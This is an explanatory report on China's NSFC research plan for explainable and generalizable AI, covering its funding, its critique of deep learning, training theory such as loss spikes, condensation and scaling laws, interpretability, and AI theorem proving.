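# Scientific goals and research directions of China's plan for explainable and generalizable AI

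## What is the plan, and what does it say is wrong with deep learning?

The Major Research Plan on explainable and generalizable next-generation AI methods is a Chinese government programme that funds basic AI research. The National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC), the state body that funds most of the country's investigator-led basic research, approved the plan in 2021 and has invited applications every year since 2022. NSFC's money comes mainly from the central budget, under the State Council regulation that governs the foundation, *国家自然科学基金条例* (2024).

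NSFC has used Major Research Plans since 2001 to steer clusters of separate grants towards a shared goal, according to *国家自然科学基金委员会交叉科学部成立、发展与展望* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), an account of the foundation's Department of Interdisciplinary Sciences. That department opened in November 2020 and runs this plan. Applicants file under code T01, which belongs to the department's office for mathematics, physics and chemistry, rather than T02, the code for the office that handles AI. The choice of code fits the plan's content, much of which looks like a mathematician's or physicist's list of objections to deep learning.

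NSFC restates the goals each year in an annual guide, beginning with *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划2022年度项目指南*; the guides for 2024 and 2026 have the same title with the year changed. Every project must contribute to one of three core scientific questions:

- **Principles of deep learning.** How do models depend on their hyperparameters (the settings that people choose before training), and what mathematical theory explains why they work?
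- **Explainable and generalizable methods.** Can researchers combine rules and learning into accurate methods that do not need large amounts of labelled data?
- **Applications in science.** Can such methods, together with new physical models and open databases, solve hard problems in scientific fields?

"Explainable" (可解释) describes a method whose workings or outputs people can understand. "Generalizable" (可通用) means usable across many fields and kinds of data. The Chinese term shares a word with the one for artificial general intelligence, but differs from the term for "generalization" in statistics, meaning how well a model performs on data outside its training set.

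The plan also aims to support China's 主导地位 ("leading" or "dominant" position) in the new round of international competition in science and technology. The Chinese term is the same in NSFC's *Notice on the Release of the "Guide to the 2023 Annual Projects"* (2023) and in the guides before and after it, but the English translations differ. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which publishes English versions of Chinese policy documents, translated it as "leading position" in the 2023 notice and as "dominant" position in NSFC's *Guide to the 2025 Annual Projects for the Major Research Program* (2025). The two versions had different translators, and the term can have either meaning, so the change in English is not evidence that the ambition has grown.

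### The money

NSFC awards three types of grant under the plan. Cultivation projects are small grants for exploratory ideas. Key support projects are larger and go to teams with established results. Integration projects combine results towards an application. The table shows what NSFC planned to award each year, as the number of projects times the direct costs of each (equipment, running expenses and labour) in millions of yuan. The last column multiplies these figures.

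| Guide | Cultivation | Key support | Integration | Total, million yuan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 20–25 × 0.8 | 6–8 × 3 | none | 34–44 |
| 2023 | 25–30 × 0.8 | 6–8 × 3 | none | 38–48 |
| 2024 | about 25 × up to 0.8 | about 6 × 3 | none | up to about 38 |
| 2025 | about 15 × 0.4 | about 6 × 3 | about 3 × 8–12 | 48–60 |
| 2026 | none | about 5 × 2 | about 4 × 3–5 | 22–30 |

*2023年度交叉科学部基金项目评审工作综述* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports that in 2023 NSFC funded 34 of 284 applications for cultivation projects and 6 of 34 for key support, for 41.76 million yuan in all. NSFC funded more cultivation projects than the guide had announced, but the total amount was within the planned range.

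The planned direct costs over five years total roughly 180–220 million yuan, or 25–31 million US dollars. In a July 2026 call for proposals, reprinted in ScienceNet's *基金委交叉科学部征集2027年度重大类型项目立项建议* (2026), NSFC's interdisciplinary department set the budget of a new Major Research Plan at 200 million yuan over eight years. NSFC's call the year before gave the same budget and duration. These figures apply to future plans, and NSFC may have set a different budget for this one in 2021. If the budget was the same, nearly all of the plan's money is already committed.

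The grant dates also support this. In 2026 NSFC dropped cultivation projects and cut key support grants from four years to three, so the larger grants from the 2025 and 2026 guides all expire on 31 December 2029. An eight-year plan starting at the beginning of 2022 would end on the same day, so the plan probably closes then. Dropping the exploratory cultivation projects looks normal for a programme in its last phase, when a small, risky project no longer has time to grow into a large one.

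### The diagnosis

Deep learning, the object of NSFC's criticism, means training neural networks that have many layers. A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers inside it, its weights. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple non-linear step to the next layer. In the plainest case training starts from labelled examples, say photographs x with their correct names y. A program compares the network's answer f(x) with y, works out which way each weight would have to move to reduce the error, and moves all of them slightly in that direction. After very many such steps the network should come close to

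f* = arg min E[ℓ(f(x), y)],

which is the function with the smallest average error ℓ among all those that the network can represent. At no point does anyone write down a rule for what a dog looks like. Whatever the network has learned about dogs lies spread across its weights, of which large models have billions, and most of the complaints follow from this.

NSFC names the same three faults in all five guides: poor robustness, poor explainability and strong dependence on data. The wording is also the same, except for a trivial change of word order in the Chinese after 2022. The 2022 guide has an extra paragraph before the goals, in which NSFC acknowledges that deep learning has made important breakthroughs but adds two faults to the list, a heavy demand for computing power and weak theoretical foundations. It proposes to combine rules with learning, end the dominance of "black-box algorithms"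 and build one system of methods that works for speech, images, video and other material.

NSFC dropped this paragraph from 2023 on. Little of its content was lost, because NSFC still calls for combining rules with learning in the core question on methods, and the core question on principles is entirely about theory. Only the complaint about computing power has no equivalent in the plan's general statements.

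The diagnosis has a clear precursor in *迈向第三代人工智能* ("Toward the third generation of artificial intelligence"), a 2020 paper by Zhang Bo, Zhu Jun and Su Hang from Tsinghua University. In the paper, the first generation of AI is symbolic. Its programs reason with knowledge that people have written down, as IBM's chess computer Deep Blue did when it beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. They are easy to understand but handle incomplete information badly. The second generation is deep learning, which uses data instead of written knowledge. Machines' error rate on ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures, fell from 50% in 2011 to 3.57% in 2015, below the human rate of 5.1%.

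Zhang and colleagues explain the weaknesses of deep learning by starting from the conditions that guarantee training will find the true function. The choice of network and error measure must not depend on the data, the supply of examples must be practically unlimited, and the examples must be complete and free of noise. Real observations are always incomplete and noisy, so the guarantee does not hold. How well the network performs outside its training data then depends on its structure, which may be too simple for the task or so flexible that it fits the noise.

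Their third generation would use knowledge, data, algorithms and computing power together. They see two routes to it. The first imitates the brain, using symbols for reasoning, numerical vectors for perception, and a way to convert the vectors into symbols. The second keeps everything in vectors and fixes the flaws in deep learning itself. They recommend pursuing both, since nobody understands the brain well enough to be sure the first will work or knows how much the second can fix.

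The Tsinghua paper and the 2022 guide describe the same two central faults, both use the term "black box", and they propose much the same remedy. NSFC also supported the paper with a grant. But NSFC cites no papers in the guides, and the complaints were already common by then. A 2020 draft call for the national "New Generation AI" project, *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2020年度第一批项目申报指南建议*, lists reliance on labelled samples, poor robustness, weak explainability and low energy efficiency as inherent limits of neural networks. The plan also draws on physics, which is marginal in the Tsinghua paper, where the cases come mostly from vision, language and games. Dai and colleagues describe the plan as developing new AI methods in combination with physical models, and "rules" in the guides often means laws of physics.

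### How the charges stand

Robustness is how well a model keeps working when its inputs are disturbed, manipulated, or unlike its training data. In the 2022 paragraph, NSFC specifically had in mind adversarial samples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to cause a mistake.

Take a model that scores a grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels. It has 10,000 inputs, each a brightness between 0 and 1, and its score is the weighted sum

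s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀₀,

where every weight is either +0.02 or −0.02. A positive score means "dog". Now shift each pixel by 0.01, one per cent of the brightness range, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Every pixel then adds 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002 to the score. That is nothing by itself, but there are 10,000 of them and they all push the same way, so the score rises by 2. A picture that stood at −1, safely "not a dog", now stands at +1.

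If the signs of the shifts had been random, the shifts would mostly have cancelled out, and the typical change would have been about 0.02, a hundred times smaller. This is why a model can tolerate ordinary noise but fail under an attack of the same size. With weights and shifts of this size, the worst-case change grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the typical random change grows only with the square root of that number, so the gap widens as the number of inputs increases.

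Near any given picture, deep networks are often close enough to linear for the same method to work. The attacker computes whether raising each pixel's value would raise or lower the score, then nudges all the pixels accordingly. Zhang and colleagues show a photograph of the Alps that the image network Inception v3 classified correctly with 94.39% confidence. After ten rounds of nudges, the picture looked the same to a human eye, but the network classified it as a dog with 99.99% confidence. They add that most defences rely on trial and error and that new attacks have often broken them soon afterwards.

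Inception v3 is an old network, so its failure does not show how models behave in 2026. The best recent restatement of the criticism comes from a forum that the Chinese Academy of Sciences held on 29–30 November 2025, *人工智能的科学基础* (2025) ("The scientific foundations of artificial intelligence"). Its abstract still lists robustness among the systemic challenges for AI, along with explainability, energy efficiency and safety, but this is expert opinion, and the abstract gives no measurements to support it. NSFC evidently shares this view, though its emphasis has moved from attackers to distribution shift, the difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. Its 2026 guide calls for simulated worlds to train robots that can handle rare events and changing conditions, and for a model that can read tissue slides despite differences between hospitals. The criticism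 therefore still holds, in a broader sense than the one NSFC began with.

A single unit inside a network gives the clearest example of poor explainability. Zhang and colleagues looked at unit 147 in a late layer of VGG-16, another image network, which responded strongly to pictures of birds. They found that it responded to one local fragment of a bird's head. Adversarial pictures of people, beer bottles and horses that contained a similar fragment also activated it, and the network classified them as birds. Someone who saw only the correct answers would have wrongly concluded that it had a concept of "bird". Explainability therefore matters for robustness too, because a person who can see what a model relies on has some chance of predicting where it will fail.

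Researchers have built many tools for explaining a network after it has been trained. Zhang and colleagues, who built some of them, warn that it is still an open question whether these explanations match how the network actually works. The criticism that deep learning is hard to explain still seemed largely valid at the end of 2025. The Academy's organizers repeat it, and in the 2025 guide NSFC was still soliciting explainable models for chemical reactions and for diagnosing rare diseases.

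Deep learning's dependence on labelled data, as distinct from its dependence on data in general, has weakened a good deal. In self-supervised training, a program hides part of the data, such as the next word of a text, and has the network predict it, so nobody has to label the data. Large language models get most of their training this way. In its core question, NSFC still asks for methods that do without large amounts of labelled data, as if that were a distant prospect, yet in its 2025 guide it asks applicants to explain why next-word prediction works so well. Labels still matter where experts must supply them, as in medicine, but dependence on them is out of date as a general criticism of deep learning.

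NSFC still seeks large datasets, even though in 2022 it wanted a framework that would reach the same accuracy with 10,000 times fewer samples. By 2026 it was asking one team to assemble at least 10 billion sequences of biological components and another to collect pathology data from 500,000 patients. The first team must then design new components using no more than 100 experimental samples, so the goal of using few samples remains at that last step but now depends on an enormous amount of data gathered beforehand.

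The demand for computing power, a criticism that NSFC stopped making, has grown most. The Academy's organizers begin their criticism with it, writing that AI depends heavily on piling up computing power and on trial and error with massive data. The plan's own requirements have also grown. NSFC set no minimum model size in 2022 or 2023. In 2024 it asked for a model with at least 7 billion parameters (mostly weights). In 2025 it asked for a model of that size trained from scratch on a trillion tokens (word fragments), which takes about 4 × 10²² arithmetic operations by the usual estimate of six per parameter per token. The 2026 pathology model must have at least 30 billion parameters, and the team must test the results in at least 100 medical institutions. The budget for direct costs is 3 to 5 million yuan, well under a million dollars. That seems too little for the work, so NSFC presumably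 expects applicants who already have the machines and the hospital partners.

The complaint about weak theory is that deep learning works better than anyone can explain. Engineers find good network designs and hyperparameters largely by trying them, and they often cannot say why a training run failed. The Academy's organizers say the basic theory still lags behind. The 2026 guide supports them in the case of scaling laws, the fairly regular curves along which larger models trained on more data improve. Developers extrapolate these curves to plan very expensive training runs, but NSFC is still asking applicants to find out what produces the curves and where they stop holding.

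## What does the plan want to know about how deep learning works?

In the first core scientific question, NSFC asks for mathematical theories of approximation, generalization error and the convergence of training algorithms, in addition to the dependence on hyperparameters. Each theory addresses one reason a trained network can be wrong. The network may be unable to represent the right answer, it may have had too few examples, or training may have stopped short of the best weights.

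### Where the error comes from

Write R(f) for the average error of a function f over all possible data. Let g be the best function of any kind and f* the best one that the network can represent. Let f̂ be the function, among those the network can represent, with the smallest error on the n training examples, and let f_T be the one that training has actually reached after T steps. Then

R(f_T) − R(g) = [R(f*) − R(g)] + [R(f̂) − R(f*)] + [R(f_T) − R(f̂)].

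The middle terms cancel, so the equation always holds. Approximation theory would bound the first bracket, which depends on the size and design of the network. Generalization theory would bound the second, which is the error from learning from n examples instead of all possible data. Convergence theory would describe how the last bracket changes with T.

Functions of many variables are hard to approximate. The obvious way to represent an unknown function is to store its values on a grid. With 10 points per axis, this takes 10 values for one variable and 10²⁰ for 20 variables, and even a small picture has thousands. In 1993 the statistician Andrew Barron proved that networks with a single hidden layer avoid this exponential growth for a suitable class of functions. With m neurons, the mean squared error is at most C/m, where C depends on the function. If C is 1, 100 neurons are enough to reduce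 the error to 0.01. With 20 inputs, each neuron has 22 adjustable numbers, so the network stores 2,200.

The proof relies on random sampling, as an opinion poll does. Every function in Barron's class is an average over infinitely many neurons. If m of them are drawn at random, the squared error of the sample average falls as 1/m, however many variables there are. But the error bound also depends on C, which can be enormous for a function that varies quickly in many directions. Much of the theory therefore consists of finding "function spaces", collections of functions for which a quantity like C does not grow too large. In 2022 NSFC asked for such spaces for several kinds of network, including recurrent networks, which read a sequence step by step and carry a summary forward, and Transformers, the design behind today's language models, in which each position can draw directly on others.

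Recurrent networks carry a summary of past inputs forward at each step, and they have trouble retaining old information. The guides call this problem 记忆灾难, which NSFC glossed in English in 2024 as the "curse of memory". If the summary keeps 90% of an old signal at each step, less than a thirty-thousandth of it is left after 100 steps. To remember for longer, the network needs a factor very close to 1, but above 1 the signal grows without limit. For some tasks, the number of neurons required grows exponentially with the length of the memory. The English version of the 2023 guide instead uses "catastrophic forgetting", which is probably a mistranslation, since the term normally means losing an old skill while learning a new one. The problem matters again because newer designs such as Mamba also carry a summary forward, and in 2024 NSFC asked whether models of this family suffer from it.

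### What happens during training

Convergence theory starts from the simplest training problem there is. Take one weight θ and the error ½λθ², a parabola with its lowest point at zero and curvature λ. The slope at θ is λθ. Gradient descent, the basic training method, subtracts the slope times a learning rate η:

θ_new = θ − ηλθ = (1 − ηλ)θ.

Every step multiplies θ by 1 − ηλ, so θ shrinks towards zero only if that factor lies between −1 and 1, which means η must be below 2/λ. With λ = 10, the limit is 0.2. At a learning rate of 0.15, the factor is −0.5, so each step takes the weight across the valley but leaves it half as far from the bottom. At 0.25, the factor is −1.5, so each step leaves the weight 1.5 times as far away. In a network with millions of weights, the direction with the sharpest curvature sets the limit.

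Simple convergence proofs assume that the learning rate η stays below 2/λ, where λ is the sharpest curvature of the loss (the training error), but real training does not stay safely below that limit. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on the "edge of stability". As gradient descent proceeds, λ rises until it hovers around 2/η, and from then on the loss goes up and down from step to step while still falling in the long run. On a fixed parabola, exceeding the limit would make gradient descent diverge. A network's curvature, however, changes as its weights move, and crossing the limit can push the weights towards regions with lower curvature.

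Sometimes the recovery comes late and the loss shoots up, which engineers call a loss spike. *COPUS* (2026), a paper on training large language models, reports that the engineers of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, saw roughly 20 spikes. Each time, they went back to a saved copy of the model from about 100 steps earlier and skipped the batch of data that had set off the spike.

Bai and colleagues trace the spikes to Adam, the training algorithm that most developers of Transformers use. Adam divides each weight's step by √v, where v is a running average of that weight's squared slopes g²:

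v_t = β₂v_{t−1} + (1 − β₂)g_t².

As training succeeds, the slopes shrink, v shrinks with them, and the effective learning rate η/√v rises until it crosses the stability limit. The slopes then start to grow. This should raise v and shorten the steps, but at the default β₂ = 0.999 each new slope makes up only a thousandth of the average, so v keeps falling while the instability builds. The loss recovers only after the slopes have become large enough to raise v again.

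This account can be checked numerically on a parabola. Adam also averages the slopes themselves, with a memory β₁, which raises the limit for η/√v from 2/λ to (2/λ)(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁). With λ = 1 and β₁ = 0.9, the limit is 38, and in runs at different learning rates the spike came each time when η/√v was about 38. The team then trained a Transformer with about 10 million parameters, and a warning sign based on curvature, sustained over three steps, matched all seven of its spikes. In a model with 187 million parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, lowering β₂ made spikes rarer. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their full proof covers only the one-dimensional parabola and that everything about real networks rests on experiment.

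The paper acknowledges NSFC grant 92270001, which *A First-Principles Theory of Slow Thinking and Active Perception* (2026) lists as a grant under the plan. The plan therefore funded at least part of the first paper's research.

### Why a large network does not just memorize

Classical generalization theory limits the second bracket by limiting the range of functions that the network can represent, but it guarantees very little for modern networks. *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* (Xu, Zhang and Zhou, 2025) starts from the well-known puzzle that a network can do well on new data even with far more parameters than training examples. Such a network can fit its examples in countless ways, some of them absurd, and the number of parameters doesn't determine which one training will find. That depends on the path training takes, so the theory of convergence and the theory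 of generalization become hard to separate.

Condensation is one candidate for an answer. In this process the neurons in a layer align into groups with similar outputs. Take neurons that compute ReLU(z) = max(0, z), and two of them whose input weights point the same way. For any α > 0,

a₁ReLU(αw·x) + a₂ReLU(w·x) = (αa₁ + a₂)ReLU(w·x),

so the pair does the work of one neuron. Xu and colleagues trained a layer of 100 neurons from very small starting weights. The neurons gathered into a few directions early on, and the number of directions grew as training continued. The network behaved like a small one that gained neurons as it needed them.

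Xu and colleagues use an "embedding principle" to explain why training the large network can still help. If you copy a neuron and split its output weight between the two copies, the wider network computes exactly the same function. Any point where the narrow network's training stalls because the slope is zero is therefore also a stalling point for the wide one. But the wide network has more directions to move in, and some may lead downhill, so it can escape where the narrow one would stay stuck.

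Whether neurons condense depends heavily on γ, a hyperparameter that controls the size of the starting weights. Developers usually draw these weights at random with standard deviation 1/m^γ, where m is roughly the width of the layer, so a larger γ means smaller weights. Theorems about very wide two-layer networks identify one regime in which the weights stay close to their starting values and another in which they move far from them. Xu and colleagues find condensation in the second. This is only a tendency, however, and in ResNet-18, a standard image network, the last convolutional layer condensed clearly but the first did not.

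Condensation may also explain some cases of "grokking", in which a network fits its training data early but does well on new data only much later. *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (2026) gives a clear but very small example, a network of 200 neurons trained on four data points with weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step. The network fits the points quickly, and then the neurons' sizes settle. Their directions converge only after that, with the spread within each of two groups shrinking roughly exponentially. The error on new points falls late, as the network approaches this condensed state.

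Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, applied the idea to a task where memorizing and reasoning give different answers. The symbols a, b, c and d stand for adding 5, adding 1, subtracting 2 and subtracting 8, so the sequence "23, a, b" should yield 29. The team trained Transformers on 14 of the 16 ordered pairs of symbols and held back c–d and d–c. A model that has memorized what each training pair does has no basis for answering c–d, while one that has learned the four operations will subtract 10.

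With large starting weights and little weight decay, the models failed even on new examples of familiar pairs. At intermediate settings, they handled familiar pairs but not the two new ones. With small starting weights and strong decay, they also solved the two new pairs. *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (2026) reports that the timing of weight decay matters too. On a task of this type, applying it during any single 5,000-step window between steps 2,500 and 17,500 gave 74–93% accuracy on unfamiliar combinations, compared with 91% when it was applied throughout training.

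In *Scalable Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning Ability of LLMs*, also under grant 92270001, Hang, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested whether any of this holds for language models that people might use. They trained a 0.9-billion-parameter model on 600 billion tokens and a 2.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion, each once with ordinary settings and once with smaller starting weights and ten times the weight decay. The second settings raised the average score across 15 benchmarks by 4.6 percentage points for the smaller model and 3.4 for the larger, though one score fell by half a point. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 21.8 to 40.2 for the smaller model and from 52.8 to 63.8 for the larger.

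These are large gains from changing two settings, but both were changed at once. In the larger model, γ rose only from 0.5 to 0.58, partly because small starting weights had made loss spikes worse, so weight decay may account for much of that model's improvement. The team describes the theoretical part, which uses a relative of the quantity C in Barron's bound, as heuristic. The pattern also fits the label "reasoning" only loosely, because on MATH, a harder set of mathematics problems, the larger model gained one point, less than it gained on several tests of common sense.

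### Building in symmetry

A developer can also reduce the number of examples a network needs by building known facts about the data into it. In 2026 NSFC invited proposals for key support projects that build geometric symmetry into networks and develop a generalization theory linking the symmetry of the data to the structure of the network.

Consider a square image of tissue under a microscope. Four rotations, each with or without a mirror flip, give eight versions of the image, and all eight deserve the same diagnosis. An ordinary network has to learn this from examples. But take any network f and define

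F(x) = ⅛[f(T₁x) + f(T₂x) + … + f(T₈x)],

where T₁ to T₈ are the eight rotations and flips. Rotating x only changes the order of the terms in the sum, so F gives the same answer for all eight versions, before it has seen a single example. Mathematicians call F invariant. If the output is itself an image, such as an outline of a tumour, it should turn along with the input, and a network with that property is equivariant. At best, one labelled image now does the work of eight.

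The gain depends on the data actually having the symmetry. A network that ignores rotation, for example, cannot tell a 6 from a 9. This is presumably why NSFC wants a theory that matches the network to the data and not just a list of symmetrical designs. Applicants must rebuild at least three current kinds of network module, such as Transformers and Mamba, and test them in at least three real applications, where the new versions must clearly beat the originals with a similar number of parameters. This condition does not limit computation. The averaged network F has exactly as many parameters as f but takes eight times the computation, so a fair comparison would hold both fixed.

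### From function spaces to large models

The wording of the core question has stayed the same, but the research directions under it have changed a lot. In 2022 NSFC called for work on approximation theory for standard network types, the shape of the "loss landscape" (the error as a function of all the weights), and training methods derived from control theory. The 2023 guide added diffusion models, which generate images, and the practice of training a general model and then adapting it. A mathematician could still have worked on most of the 2023 topics without studying large language models.

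That changed in 2024, when NSFC made large models a separate research direction. It asked about scaling laws, abilities that emerge as models grow, and chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering. A Transformer does a fixed amount of computation per token, so writing more tokens lets it do more computation, but this does not explain when the steps will be right. The 2024 guide was also the first to mention the edge of stability and loss spikes. In 2025 NSFC added grokking and condensation, and cut the classical part of the list to one sentence on function spaces and error analysis.

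The field has changed in the same way. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, describe a shift from a mathematical study of what is possible to a science aimed at predicting how real systems behave. They compare the emerging theory to mechanics in physics because it focuses more on averages and measurable laws than on worst-case guarantees. They also partly disagree with the complaint that neural networks are black boxes, since researchers can record every weight and gradient during training. In their view, the obstacle is complexity rather than opacity.

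Scaling laws show how the old and new questions connect. Developers often fit the loss of a model with N parameters, trained on D tokens, by a formula such as

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b.

The term with N corresponds to approximation error, since a bigger network would reduce it, and the term with D resembles the error from limited data. E remains at any size. If a is 0.3, doubling the parameters cuts the N term by about 19%. But developers measure the exponents rather than derive them, so every extrapolation is uncertain.

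In 2026, with no cultivation projects left, NSFC put most of this agenda into one integration project on training dynamics. The team must trace scaling laws back to learning rate, batch size, weight decay and other settings, and turn the result into rules for tuning. It must also explain loss spikes and why models tend to memorize or reason. The team must test both parts on models with at least 1 billion parameters. It must also model why at least three mainstream optimizers (training algorithms such as Adam) converge at different speeds, and design a new architecture. The new architecture must train on at least 30 billion tokens of real data and beat a classical decoder-only Transformer, which predicts each token from the ones before it.

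Much of this list, including initialization, weight decay, spikes, and memorizing versus reasoning, matches the papers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. "Condensation" is also largely that group's word, since other researchers call similar behaviour alignment or weight clustering. Some overlap is natural in an integration project, but this much suggests that one group has strongly influenced how NSFC frames the question.

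The required scale is tiny by industrial standards. NSFC sets no minimum size for the new architecture, but training a model with 1 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens would take about 1.8 × 10²⁰ operations. By Meta's figures, its 2024 model Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, about 200,000 times as many. The leading models of 2026 probably took even more. The requirement is small even by the plan's own standards, because the larger model that Hang and colleagues trained took about 80 times as much computation as the 1-billion-parameter model would.

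Because the test is small, a team can afford to repeat it many times with different settings, even on the project's modest budget. A single AI chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second would finish such a run in about five days. Many small runs are more useful than one large run for studying hyperparameters. A small test is harder to justify for the new architecture, since a design that does better at small scale may do worse at a larger one. Hang and colleagues found that starting weights with a fixed standard deviation of 0.02 gave the lower loss in their smallest models and a clearly higher loss in their largest, even though all of those models had fewer than a billion parameters.

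### Does the theory come too late?

Many engineers would say that this kind of theory explains what they have already found by trial and error, using models too small to matter. For example, the practical advice from the work on loss spikes is to lower β₂, but Bai and colleagues note that several large language model projects had already moved to 0.95 or less. Simon and colleagues concede that theory plays little role in the daily practice of deep learning.

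Their reply is partly historical. Steam engines came before thermodynamics, which went on to explain far more than engines, and aeroplanes flew before aerodynamics made them better. These cases show that a theory can be useful even if it comes after the technology, but not that deep learning will get one. Their better evidence is hyperparameter transfer. Developers can use the theory of very wide networks to work out how to change learning rates and starting weights as a model gets wider, so that settings tuned on a small model stay close to the best ones for a large model. They can then choose settings before the expensive run by tuning a model that costs much less to train. The tuning rules that NSFC wants from its integration project would be a success of the same type, if they hold for models with well over 1 billion parameters.

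NSFC is also offering a second source of funding for these questions. In a notice dated 4 November 2026, reprinted in ScienceNet's *基金委发布5个重点专项2026年度项目申报指南* (2026), it invited applications to a programme on the mathematical and physical foundations of AI (人工智能的数理基础). This is one of five programmes that NSFC leads in the current round of the National Key R&D Program, a separate state scheme with tighter targets. Projects in that scheme must normally cover every assessment target in their research direction, whereas applicants to the plan write their own goals. The application period runs from 13 November to 8 December 2026. The telephone number for questions about the research directions, 010-62328382, is also the plan's contact number.

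The same office therefore seems to be handling both schemes. They already fund some of the same research, since the papers on loss spikes and on language model reasoning both acknowledge an earlier Key R&D grant as well as one from the plan. If the plan closes at the end of 2029, work on its first core question would most likely continue under the new programme.

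## How are explainable and generalizable systems to be built?

The plan's remedy, set out in its second core scientific question, is to combine rules with learning. The resulting methods should be explainable and generalizable, but NSFC has defined "generalizable" much more concretely than "explainable".

In 2022 NSFC invited a team to build one framework for at least three kinds of data, from a list that included video, speech, natural language, geographic data and point clouds (sets of points measured by laser scanners). A method could meet this requirement and still be far from artificial general intelligence (AGI), even though the Chinese terms for "generalizable" and AGI share the word 通用, "general-purpose". The term for "generalizable", 可通用, adds the character 可, "can", and literally means "can be put to general use".

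None of the five guides contains the full Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, but NSFC has begun to apply 通用 ("general-purpose") to whole systems. It asked for a general-purpose large model in 2025 and a simulated world for general-purpose agents in 2026. The plan's ambition has moved somewhat closer to AGI, although its title has not changed.

NSFC sets minimum numbers of parameters, data types and hospitals, but it sets no comparable test for explainability. It never says how well a person must understand a method or how to measure that understanding. In 2022, and in nearly the same words in 2023, it proposed to overcome the opacity of neural networks by merging them with "knowledge-driven symbolic computing", meaning programs that work with explicit statements and rules. People can then understand part of the system because of how it was built.

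### Reading a network after training

The alternative is to train an ordinary network and then work out what happens inside it. This is called mechanistic interpretability, which Simon and colleagues define as the search for the features, circuits and learned algorithms that produce a network's behaviour.

One well-understood circuit lets a language model repeat a name, for example when a text mentions "Ada Quill" and later "Ada" again. At the first mention, an attention head, the part of a Transformer that moves information between positions, marks "Quill" as the word that came after "Ada". When "Ada" returns, another head uses that mark to find "Quill" and makes it the likely next word. The rule works for any pair of words, including names that never occurred in training.

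Most of a network is harder to read, because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second, simpler network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite a layer's output h as

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … ,

where the d's are directions from a very large dictionary and all but a few of the a's are zero. They look at which texts activate a direction, guess what it stands for, and then remove it to see whether the model's behaviour changes as expected.

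This worked on models with billions of parameters by mid-2024, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026). But they also report that current methods explain many behaviours only partly, work poorly when the data change and are hard to apply to the largest models. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) adds that most successful explanations concern narrow tasks with fixed inputs, and that few findings have improved performance.

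NSFC never names mechanistic interpretability in the guides. It comes closest in 2025, when it asks about the mechanisms behind chain-of-thought reasoning. Given the field's record, it is reasonable to prefer systems that are understandable by design. However, Barez and colleagues expect analysis after training to stay important for some time, because the systems in use are still conventional networks. The same is probably true of the plan's products. A pathology model with 30 billion parameters will need this kind of analysis unless its builders find a quite different design.

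### A network proposes, a checker decides

Theorem proving is the clearest case of combining rules with learning. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. A small program called the checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic.

To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, a network might propose writing the numbers as 2k and 2m. The checker accepts this because it follows from the definition of "even". The network must then show that 2k + 2m is twice a whole number. It proposes k + m as that number, the checker confirms the algebra, and the proof is complete. If the network had proposed km, the checker would have rejected it, and the network could have tried again.

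This means the network can be less reliable. Suppose a proof takes ten steps and the network gets each one right half the time. Without a checker, it produces a correct proof about once in 1,000 attempts. If a checker rejects every wrong step at once, the network needs two tries per step on average, or 20 in all. Real proofs are harder, since many valid steps lead nowhere and the program has to back up. But the checker never accepts a false proof, however badly the network guesses, and every accepted proof can serve as new training data.

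The weak point is the translation from ordinary mathematics into Lean. The checker establishes that the proof fits the formal statement, but not that the statement is what the mathematician meant. For example, Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 2 − 3 equals 0. Someone who forgets this can prove a different claim from the one they intended.

NSFC approached this idea gradually. In 2022 and 2023 it offered small cultivation grants for general work on combining data with knowledge. In 2024 it moved the topic to the larger key support projects and added logical reasoning. In 2025 it settled on theorem proving and asked for databases of formal mathematics, better translation into formal language and "highly automated theorem proving". In 2026 Lean is only one of several tasks on which applicants can test AI agents for science.

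The 2025 grants began in January 2026, and by the end of that year AI companies had achieved much of what the grants were meant to achieve. In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI (October 2026) reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that a version in Lean followed a day after the proof. Axiom Math (October 2026) announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Dozens of AI agents translated it in 24 days and found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

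However, a checked proof does not make the network explainable. A mathematician can learn from the proof why the theorem is true, but not why the network took that approach or whether it will solve the next problem. Most of the plan's applications also lack a checker. For example, no program can confirm a diagnosis from a tissue slide by logic alone.

### Separating memory from reasoning

An ordinary language model uses the same weights to store facts and to reason. For a 2025 integration project, NSFC wanted an architecture that separates these functions and arranges memory in levels. Training the required 7-billion-parameter model from scratch on a trillion tokens would take about 29,000 hours on one chip of the speed assumed earlier, or roughly 60,000 dollars at two dollars an hour. The budget of 8–12 million yuan would therefore also cover many smaller trials.

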